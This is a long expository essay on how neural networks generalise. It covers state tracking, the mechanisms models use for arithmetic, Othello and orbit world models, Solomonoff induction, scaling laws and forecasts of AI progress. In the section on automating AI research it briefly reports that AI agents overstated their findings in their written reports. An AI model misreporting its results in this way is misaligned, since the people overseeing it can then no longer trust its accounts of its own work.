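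The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. It also assumes an idealised form of attention, a slightly unusual normalisation step, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) warns that results in this field are sensitive to such assumptions.

Real models also make mistakes. If a model updates the order correctly 99.9% of the time, its chance of making 1,000 updates without an error is about 37%. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 swaps between rooms. When the models reasoned in writing, three solved all five documents, but five solved at most one.

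The content of a model's written steps also affects how well it generalises. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models had to carry out new combinations of familiar operations. They did worse when the written steps left out the remaining operations and the current input, because the next step then lacked information it needed. This fits the theory, in which the text has to contain the whole state.

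Language models may have better ways to keep track of a state than writing it out in text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a language model to feed an internal state back into itself as it read. On sequences with more updates than it had seen in training, this model was more accurate than one that reasoned in text.

Recurrent networks have a state of this kind by design, but many recent ones use a simplified update to train in parallel. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), some of these networks gain little from being recurrent, but a small change that makes the update depend on the input lets a single layer follow permutations. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into computer code that occasionally prints its variables. Recurrent networks with suitable updates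 did well, while transformers still failed. Yet when *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several recurrent designs on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of 512, all had low accuracy on permutations of five items, so an architecture's ability to express the general procedure does not guarantee that training will find it.

### Two learned ways to follow a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied what method transformers learn when they have to answer without writing out steps. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, mostly a Pythia model with 160 million weights, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects.

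The researchers first worked out what different algorithms would look like inside the network. In one test, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for every position up to some point. They measured how many positions they had to restore to recover the original answer. That number would grow by one with each layer if the network applied one shuffle per layer, and would double with each layer if it combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs.

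It roughly doubled, and the share of final orders that a probe could read also grew about exponentially with depth. The models had therefore learned something like the pairing method. They showed no sign of applying the shuffles one by one, which is unsurprising because the 160-million-weight model has only 12 layers. They also didn't use the fixed-depth shortcut for three objects, which is more surprising.

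Some models also used a heuristic based on parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce a given order of the cards. They computed the parity in their early layers, which ruled out half of the possible orders, and used pairing to find the rest of the answer. These models tended to generalise less well than those that relied on pairing alone. On longer sequences, they often still got the parity right after they had started to get the order wrong.

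Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. With 12 layers, doubling could in principle handle up to 4,096 shuffles, so the theoretical depth limit does not explain a failure soon after 100. The models had learned the structure of a general algorithm, but in a form that worked only up to about the training length.

Li and colleagues caution that a model must pass their tests if it uses a given algorithm, but that passing doesn't prove it does. The models were also small and trained specifically for this task, so the results don't show whether large language models use pairing when they follow a story or a program.

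### Rules for arithmetic

A network could also do arithmetic by either a general procedure or a set of narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Each model had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately. Using patching, the researchers found a circuit in the 8-billion-weight Llama that reproduced 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers accounted for most of this performance.

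Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. The only number whose score all three raise is 158, which is the correct answer to 226 − 68, even though none of them performs the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

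They then deleted the neurons one type at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts to which the deleted heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Deleting neurons from several relevant heuristics at once lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number from irrelevant ones. This is good evidence that the model uses the patterns.

The reason for the model's mistakes is less clear. On average, slightly more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected too few to apply. The heuristics promoted the right answer somewhat less strongly on the wrongly answered prompts.

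### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied much the same models but reached a different conclusion. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

In all three models, the representation of a number combined its position on a line with its positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix. On the circle of period 10, for example, 37 is at 0.7 of a turn and 25 is at 0.5. These add to 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2, so the sum ends in 2. On the circle of period 100, 0.37 + 0.25 = 0.62, so the last two digits are 62. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same position on every circle but different positions on the line. Small networks add angles in the same way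 when they learn modular addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this description by patching GPT-J's activations. Restoring the complete activation for one of the numbers raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Restoring only the fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations varied most and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine components. So the helix contains most of what the model uses for addition.

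Kantamneni and Tegmark also located the main stages of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads bring the two helices together at the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn this into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices into one. This step does the addition, so that part of their proposed algorithm is conjectural, though the stages before and after it are well supported.

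### One mechanism or two?

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron whose input follows a wave of period 10 is most active for sums with certain last digits, so someone sorting neurons by pattern could label it a last-digit heuristic. A neuron whose input follows a wave of period 100 could likewise look like a heuristic for a range of results. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, researchers have since traced addition to 28 neurons that each follow a wave. Anthropic's researchers found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one path for the approximate size of a sum and another for its last digit.

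The two accounts still differ on how general the model's method is. A few waves should cover every sum in a range if they come from a shared representation and combine systematically, but gaps can appear anywhere if each neuron is a separately memorised rule. GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so its method is at least unreliable. Its representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so its method for two-digit numbers may not extend to three-digit ones. The helix worked less well for multiplication by 1.5 and whole-number division than for addition, whereas the bag of heuristics covers all four basic operations.

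More recent work has not settled the matter. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies questions such as whether 900 metres is longer than 3 kilometres, where the larger number has the smaller unit. It finds that heuristics describe the models' behaviour well, but does not rule out that the same model also contains an exact computation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

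GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 date from 2021 to 2024, and in these experiments they had to answer in a single token. The findings therefore don't describe how a current reasoning model works out a long sum in writing. Writing out the steps makes a general procedure much easier to follow, because the school method deals with one digit at a time and passes only the carry to the next step.

### Board states in Othello networks

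Researchers have asked the same question about world models, which are internal representations of the situation that produced the data. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a transformer learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown a board or told the rules. A nonlinear probe could recover most of the board from the transformer's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves often changed to match.

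Linear probes did poorly at first because they classified Othello pieces as black or white. The network plays both sides in turn, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works well if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer network represents the board this way. The original network had only about 25 million weights, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to larger models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also supports the idea that these models learn the board.

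An Othello network can represent the whole board and still compute it with narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found many separate heuristics in the network, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow simple rules about the board. According to that paper's summary of earlier work, the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. A successful probe for the board therefore shows what the network represents, but not whether the network computes it with one procedure or hundreds of rules.

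### Does the network build on the board?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test of a trained network's inductive bias. A person who understands Othello would expect a new fact about a position to hold regardless of which moves led to it. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. They then checked whether it gave the same answer for different move sequences that led to the same board, and different answers for different boards. They repeated this with many random labellings.

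In a separate test, they trained networks to work out simple facts about the board, such as which colour has more pieces. The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict moves with one that started from random weights. In the first two columns, a score of 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers | Which colour has more pieces |
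|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| First trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

By the first two measures, learning to play gave the network no bias towards the board. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained network tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. This makes sense because it could meet its training objective without telling such boards apart.

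The last column complicates this conclusion because the trained network was much better at using the board to count pieces. Its activations probably contain both the board and the history of moves, and it can fit a few random labels with either. The test therefore shows that the network doesn't favour the board when it learns something new. This is compatible with the evidence that it represents the board and uses it to choose moves.

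### Orbits without Newton

The best-known result from the same paper is about planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to many other things. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to test whether it would go beyond prediction, as Newton did. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

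They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula to describe them, it returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the predictions came from a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

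The strange formulas confirm that the network's predictions were wrong, but they don't show that it computes cosines, because a search of this kind returns its best formula for any set of numbers. The wrong predictions are more informative, because they show that the network could not readily use what it had learned about orbits to predict forces.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Their predictions were mostly poor too. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise a physical law unprompted, not whether they could apply one. All three models are also well behind current ones.

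### Ellipses or forces

A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced the orbit result to choices in the training set-up. It first examined the encoding of positions. The original set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. After training, the network's input vectors still gave only a rough map of space. A network needs accurate positions to compute accurate distances, and it needs those distances to compute forces.

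The researchers therefore trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better than those that used bins, but they did not represent forces precisely until the researchers also limited how much of the past the networks could use.

The reason lies in Newton's equation. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then, in units where the sun's pull has strength 1,

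$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\vec r_i}{\|\vec r_i\|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute something like that last term, while one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve.

Linear probes of networks given two positions recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the properties of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the figures were roughly reversed. The networks given more positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

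This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn Newtonian quantities from orbits, but it supports the original finding that good prediction doesn't guarantee them. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they did not show that the networks use the forces. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, whereas the earlier experiment varied the masses, and two positions would not be enough to infer an unknown mass.

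Fitting an ellipse is less narrow than a single arithmetic heuristic, because it works for any planet that orbits a lone sun. It fails only when that condition doesn't hold, for example if a second sun appears. Whether an algorithm counts as general therefore depends on the range of inputs someone has in mind.

### What decides the outcome

Training favours any method that lowers the loss, so a narrow rule can persist if the training data contain few cases where it fails. The Othello network could ignore some differences between boards because they did not affect the legal moves. More varied data can rule out narrow rules, as in the in-context learning experiments where transformers trained on many regression tasks solved new ones.

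Earlier training also affects which method a model learns. Li and colleagues could push models towards the parity heuristic by first training them to predict parity. When they started instead with documents in which certain shuffles tended to occur together, the models always learned plain pairing. Model size had little effect.

With longer training, small networks that first memorise modular addition can learn a general method much later. But Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B was already using heuristics when it first became competent at arithmetic, after 23,000 training steps. It kept refining them until training ended at 143,000 steps, with no sign that a different mechanism took over. The small networks trained on the same short addition table thousands of times, usually with weight decay, so their late change of method is weak evidence about language models.

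Theory is most useful for showing what a network cannot do. If the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is right, no amount of data will teach a transformer of fixed depth to track the order of five cards through any number of shuffles without writing out intermediate steps. Theory can also show that a general solution exists, but not how likely training is to find it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. They could usually identify the mechanism within the first 10,000 training steps, but they did so by watching the model's errors. If the model learned to get parities right before the full order, that was a sign it was learning the parity heuristic.

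## How far does this understanding go toward general intelligence?

The Othello, orbit and addition tasks each test one narrow ability, whereas people use a single language model to write software, summarise contracts and prove theorems. A theory of general intelligence could define it, explain why present models are so general, or predict what future models will do. So far, theorists have made the most progress on the definition.

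### Two definitions of intelligence

The best-known formal definition grew out of a theory of prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff asked how likely a computer is to print a given string if someone feeds it a random program. If a fair coin toss decides every bit, a particular program of $|p|$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ adds up these probabilities for all the programs whose output begins with $x$. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025),

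$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad P(a \mid x) = \frac{P(xa)}{P(x)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and the second formula gives the probability that the next symbol is $a$. Prediction by this rule is Solomonoff induction.

Suppose only two programs print a string beginning with 0101. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only ones. The first is 4 bits shorter, so it has 16 times the weight of the second, and the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. A 1 would rule out the first program. A real universal computer has infinitely many such programs.

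A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is very low for a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost always about a million bits for a record of a million coin tosses. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the shortest program for a string is the one that random typing is most likely to produce.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended this idea from prediction to action. They defined the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

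$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is intelligent by this measure if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count most. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that combines Solomonoff induction with decision theory.

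The ranking of agents depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Suppose two environments have complexities of 10 and 12 bits, so the first counts four times as much. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores 3.7, and beats one that earns 0.6 and 1.0, which scores 3.4. In a language where the complexities are swapped, the scores are 1.3 and 4.6, and the second agent wins. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, some choice of language brings its score close to the maximum.

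François Chollet proposed a rival definition in 2019, in which intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The score rises with the difficulty of the generalisation and falls with the amount of built-in knowledge and experience the system needed. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and become equally good, the one who needed a thousand games counts as more intelligent than the one who needed ten million. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't capture this difference, because it gives the same score to any two agents that behave alike. Chollet applied his idea in the ARC puzzles, where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair. His formal definition also measures difficulty by program length, so it too depends on the choice of programming language.

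Both definitions belong at Marr's computational level. They specify what an intelligent system achieves, and Chollet's also specifies what the system needs to achieve it, but many different algorithms could satisfy either definition.

### No free lunch

Explaining why language models are so general requires first explaining why anything can learn at all. Ebtekar and colleagues use the example mentioned earlier of an unknown function in arithmetic modulo 19, which maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Each of the other 16 inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so $19^{16}$ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. At every unseen input, these functions are split evenly among the 19 outputs. For example, $19^{15}$ of them map 0 to 0, and just as many map 0 to 9.

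In general, $m$ observations of a function from $n$ inputs to $k$ outputs leave $k^{n-m}$ candidate functions, and equally many of them give each possible output at an unseen input. A learner that considers all functions equally likely therefore has a $1/k$ chance of being right about a new input, however much it has seen. Averaged over all functions, every learner has this same accuracy on new inputs, which is a simple version of the No Free Lunch theorem.

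Experience with earlier problems doesn't help by itself. Even if a learner has seen the complete solutions to a thousand problems, every possible function is still a candidate for the next one, and the same count applies. So a bias's past success can't justify it without some further assumption.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11, and every creature that gives a wrong answer dies. If all functions were equally common in the original population, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will give the right answer on the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first. Selection improves on chance only if some functions were more common from the start. They suggest that this was true of early life, because simple molecular machinery forms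 more often than complicated machinery.

Learning is still possible in practice, because nothing suggests that real-world functions are drawn at random from all possible ones. But the theorem shows that training data alone cannot explain why a language model, or any other learner, is right about new cases. Part of the explanation must be an inductive bias that suits real-world functions.

### Programs that are short given what we know

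Ebtekar and colleagues think this bias should be a modified form of Solomonoff's. The original is a weighted mixture of predictors, so the probability it gives to any data is at least as large as any one predictor's probability multiplied by that predictor's weight. If a predictor takes 100 bits to describe, its weight is $2^{-100}$, and the mixture's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most 100 bits, whatever the data are. Over a million symbols, that is 0.0001 bits per symbol.

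The guarantee is much weaker against a predictor that relies on a lot of background knowledge, because describing that knowledge might take billions of bits. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the universal computer access to $q$, a store of all the information already available to the learner, and favour programs that are short when they can consult it. For example, a person with an internet connection can reproduce *Hamlet* with a short command, whereas a person with an isolated computer would need the whole text. No short command can retrieve next year's sports results today, even though they take up far less space than the play.

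Let $M^q$ be the universal predictor with access to $q$, let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$, and let $L$ be the total log loss on the data $x$. Their main theorem is

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; \mathrm{MI}^q(p:x) + c, \qquad \mathrm{MI}^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $c$ depends only on the universal computer, and $M^{p,q}$ has access to both $p$ and $q$. The quantity $\mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits the universal predictor would save on the data if it could also read the rival's code.

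If the data are 100 coin tosses and the rival's code happens to contain the results, the rival can win by about 100 bits. If the code contains a billion random bits unrelated to the data, the rival gains almost nothing from them, although the older guarantee would have allowed it a lead of a billion bits. A companion theorem shows that no short program can create information about the data, so a rival can do much better only if it had some of that information in advance.

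This result is elegant but relative. It implies that no realistic alternative will predict much better than $M^q$, but not, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, that $M^q$ will predict well. It also allows unlimited computing time. So even if the theorem identifies the right bias for an ideal learner, we need a separate argument that trained networks have anything like it.

### Do language models approximate the ideal?

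*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) separates two versions of the claim that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction. In one, a trained transformer does this on its prompt, with its weights fixed. In the other, the training process does it, with the entire training corpus as the string to predict. Evidence for one version need not support the other.

Some of the best evidence about training comes from untrained networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* studied networks that compute functions of yes-or-no inputs and found that random weights produce functions with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability roughly follows $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is its length after compression by the Lempel–Ziv method, which many file compressors use. The networks are therefore biased toward compressible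 functions before they see any data.

In 2024 Buzaglo and colleagues proved that wide networks with random weights disproportionately compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Ebtekar and colleagues cite this result but point out that a narrow network resembles a small circuit, which is not quite the same as a short program. It is also doubtful how much this bias explains, because the earlier experiments and proofs on guess and check show that random weights that fit the data can generalise much worse than weights found by gradient descent. Another proposal links the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit for its function, but nobody has shown that ordinary training minimises the proposal's measure of weight size.

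The most direct evidence for the version about prompts is a 2024 experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs run with a time limit. The networks learned to approximate Solomonoff induction in context, but they learned it from data designed for that purpose, whereas language models learn from human text. Language models' in-context learning resembles Bayesian prediction in some respects, but in many tests a Bayesian predictor with a narrow prior would look similar to one with the broad prior of Solomonoff induction.

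Chain-of-thought reasoning also brings transformers closer to the ideal in one way, because it lets them carry out computations that a single forward pass can't. That widens the range of programs they could imitate, but it is little evidence of which ones they tend to imitate. Ebtekar and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and most of it concerns small networks, so their suggestion that frontier systems roughly approximate the ideal is still a conjecture.

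### Objections to the ideal

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the theory offers machine learning much less than its supporters hope. One reason is a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that every predictor a computer can run has a sequence that defeats it. Each symbol in the sequence is 0 if the predictor gives 1 more than a 50% chance of coming next, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore loses at least one bit on every symbol, although a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own generates the sequence perfectly. Adding that program to the predictor only produces a new predictor, which another sequence defeats in the same way.

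No computable predictor can therefore be universal. The argument does not rule out Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no computer can calculate it. A computer can produce estimates that approach its probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is.

Any real network can at best approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg shows that every computable predictor counts as such an approximation under some choice of universal computer and time limit. The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore empty until someone specifies which universal computer they mean and how close the match has to be.

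Any universal computer can imitate any other, so two computers' measures of complexity differ by at most the length of the imitating program. Supporters often reply on this basis that the choice of computer hardly matters. But if that program takes 1,000 bits, the prior weights that the two computers give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of $2^{1000}$, and the data would have to supply 1,000 bits of evidence to offset the difference.

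*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the usual replies also conflict with each other. Supporters answer the objection about language by pointing out that the different versions converge in the long run, and they answer the objection about computability by recommending computable approximations. But those approximations do not always converge, so anyone who relies on them has to give up the first reply.

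Ebtekar and colleagues have a better answer about language. If a more suitable language is available to the learner, it is already in $q$, so a program can refer to it in a few bits. This makes the theorem a fair comparison between methods that people could actually use, but it is less helpful for explaining trained models. They allow $q$ to include a trained model's weights when the question is how the model learns something further. A program that runs the model is then very short, but only because someone has already trained the model, so the program's shortness cannot explain why the weights are good.

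Sterkenburg and colleagues' doubts about compression bounds apply here too. The classical guarantees concern the capacity of a whole class of functions and hold even if each function in it is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of the individual function that training finds, so anyone who explains a network's success by that simplicity has to assume that simple functions suit the data.

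They consider three ways to defend the assumption. One is to argue that the world itself is simple, which is hard to establish in general. Another is to argue that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. That seems plausible for a curated set of photographs, but less so for text that developers gather from the internet with little preparation. The last is to defend the bias separately for each kind of data. For example, a 2025 paper by Batterman and Woodward argues that natural images have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Other research has found that the usual simplicity bias of networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for data in tables.

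This last approach is the most promising because it produces claims that experiments can test. Its disadvantage is that it replaces one explanation of generality with many explanations of success in particular domains. A language model's generality may have many domain-specific causes, but nobody has yet combined them into an account that covers most of what the model can do.

### What scaling laws predict

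Predictions about future models have mostly come from measurement. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the loss closely follows

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms are the costs of a limited model and limited data. Their estimates were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, with the loss in nats per token. (Researchers who later refitted some of the same data got noticeably different values.)

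For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Engineers can use the formula to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data, but they can't tell from the drop in loss whether the larger model will be able to prove theorems.

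One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a certain kind of problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 2% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.00004. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss but very different abilities.

Many tasks also require a series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A gradual improvement in prediction can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

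The formula also covers only the first stage of development, in which a model learns to predict text. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists three other sources of recent progress: reinforcement learning (training a model on the results of its own attempts), extra computation while the model answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. All three can change what a model does in ways that the curve for its loss on text doesn't predict.

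Averages of test results have a similar limitation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. Newer models have replaced both, but the example shows that a model with a higher overall score can still score lower on a particular ability.

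### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have therefore had to extrapolate each ability from its own past results. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

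Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture. The table combines results from both sources. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematical problems whose answers a program can check, OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains programming problems.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath at the end of 2025, median of a survey | 40% | 40.7% |
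| OSWorld at the end of 2025, median of the same survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026, Todd's estimate | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, Todd's estimate | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026, most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, median of over 1,000 researchers | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

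The survey's median forecasts were close for most of its benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low for one on cybersecurity. Its forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. So people could predict some results well at least a year ahead, and "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong.

Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd attributes the errors partly to expecting, like many forecasters, that it would fall back towards the earlier trend. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. If a score tends to double in a fixed time, then after a rise from 2% to 4% we should expect a rise from 10% to 20% in the same time, rather than from 10% to 12%. Todd correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

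None of these forecasts came from a theory of how networks generalise or from knowledge of their internal mechanisms. Forecasters made the accurate ones, and many of the inaccurate ones, by extending a trend. A trend doesn't explain why progress on an ability should continue or stop, which forecasters needed to know about mathematics in 2024.

### What current models can and can't do

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027, expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new idea. The gap turned out to be small, at least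 in mathematics.

The same month's results from machine learning research were much weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and they overstated their findings in their written reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. The test covers only one invention, so it can't establish how often models would fail on others.

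Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models reached the standard expected of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

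According to Hong and colleagues, benchmarks can exaggerate practical ability, partly because many include only tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests. The contrast with mathematics fits this explanation. A program can check a formal proof, whereas judging a research plan takes an expert, so developers can give a model far more practice with reliable feedback in mathematics. This plausibly explains the pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but the explanation is based on how people train and test the models, not on any definition of general intelligence.

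Models can speed up research despite these weaknesses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a report on progress at Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI doing AI research is probably responsible for most of the increase. Models can contribute this much by writing code and running experiments, even if people still choose the questions and invent most of the methods.

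### Ability without an explanation

Engineers have built very general systems without an account of how these systems work. Scaling laws helped them allocate computing power well, and theory helped them choose settings such as learning rates. But nobody needed a description of a language model's algorithms, or a theorem explaining its generalisation, to train one that can solve famous open problems.

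This success is also poor evidence for any particular theory of intelligence. Universal induction would lead us to expect powerful general learners, but so would the view that a large enough model trained on enough text accumulates a vast number of narrower methods. Researchers have traced both reusable operations and collections of heuristics in trained models. Better test scores can't show which of these accounts for most of a model's performance, because different algorithms can produce the same answers.

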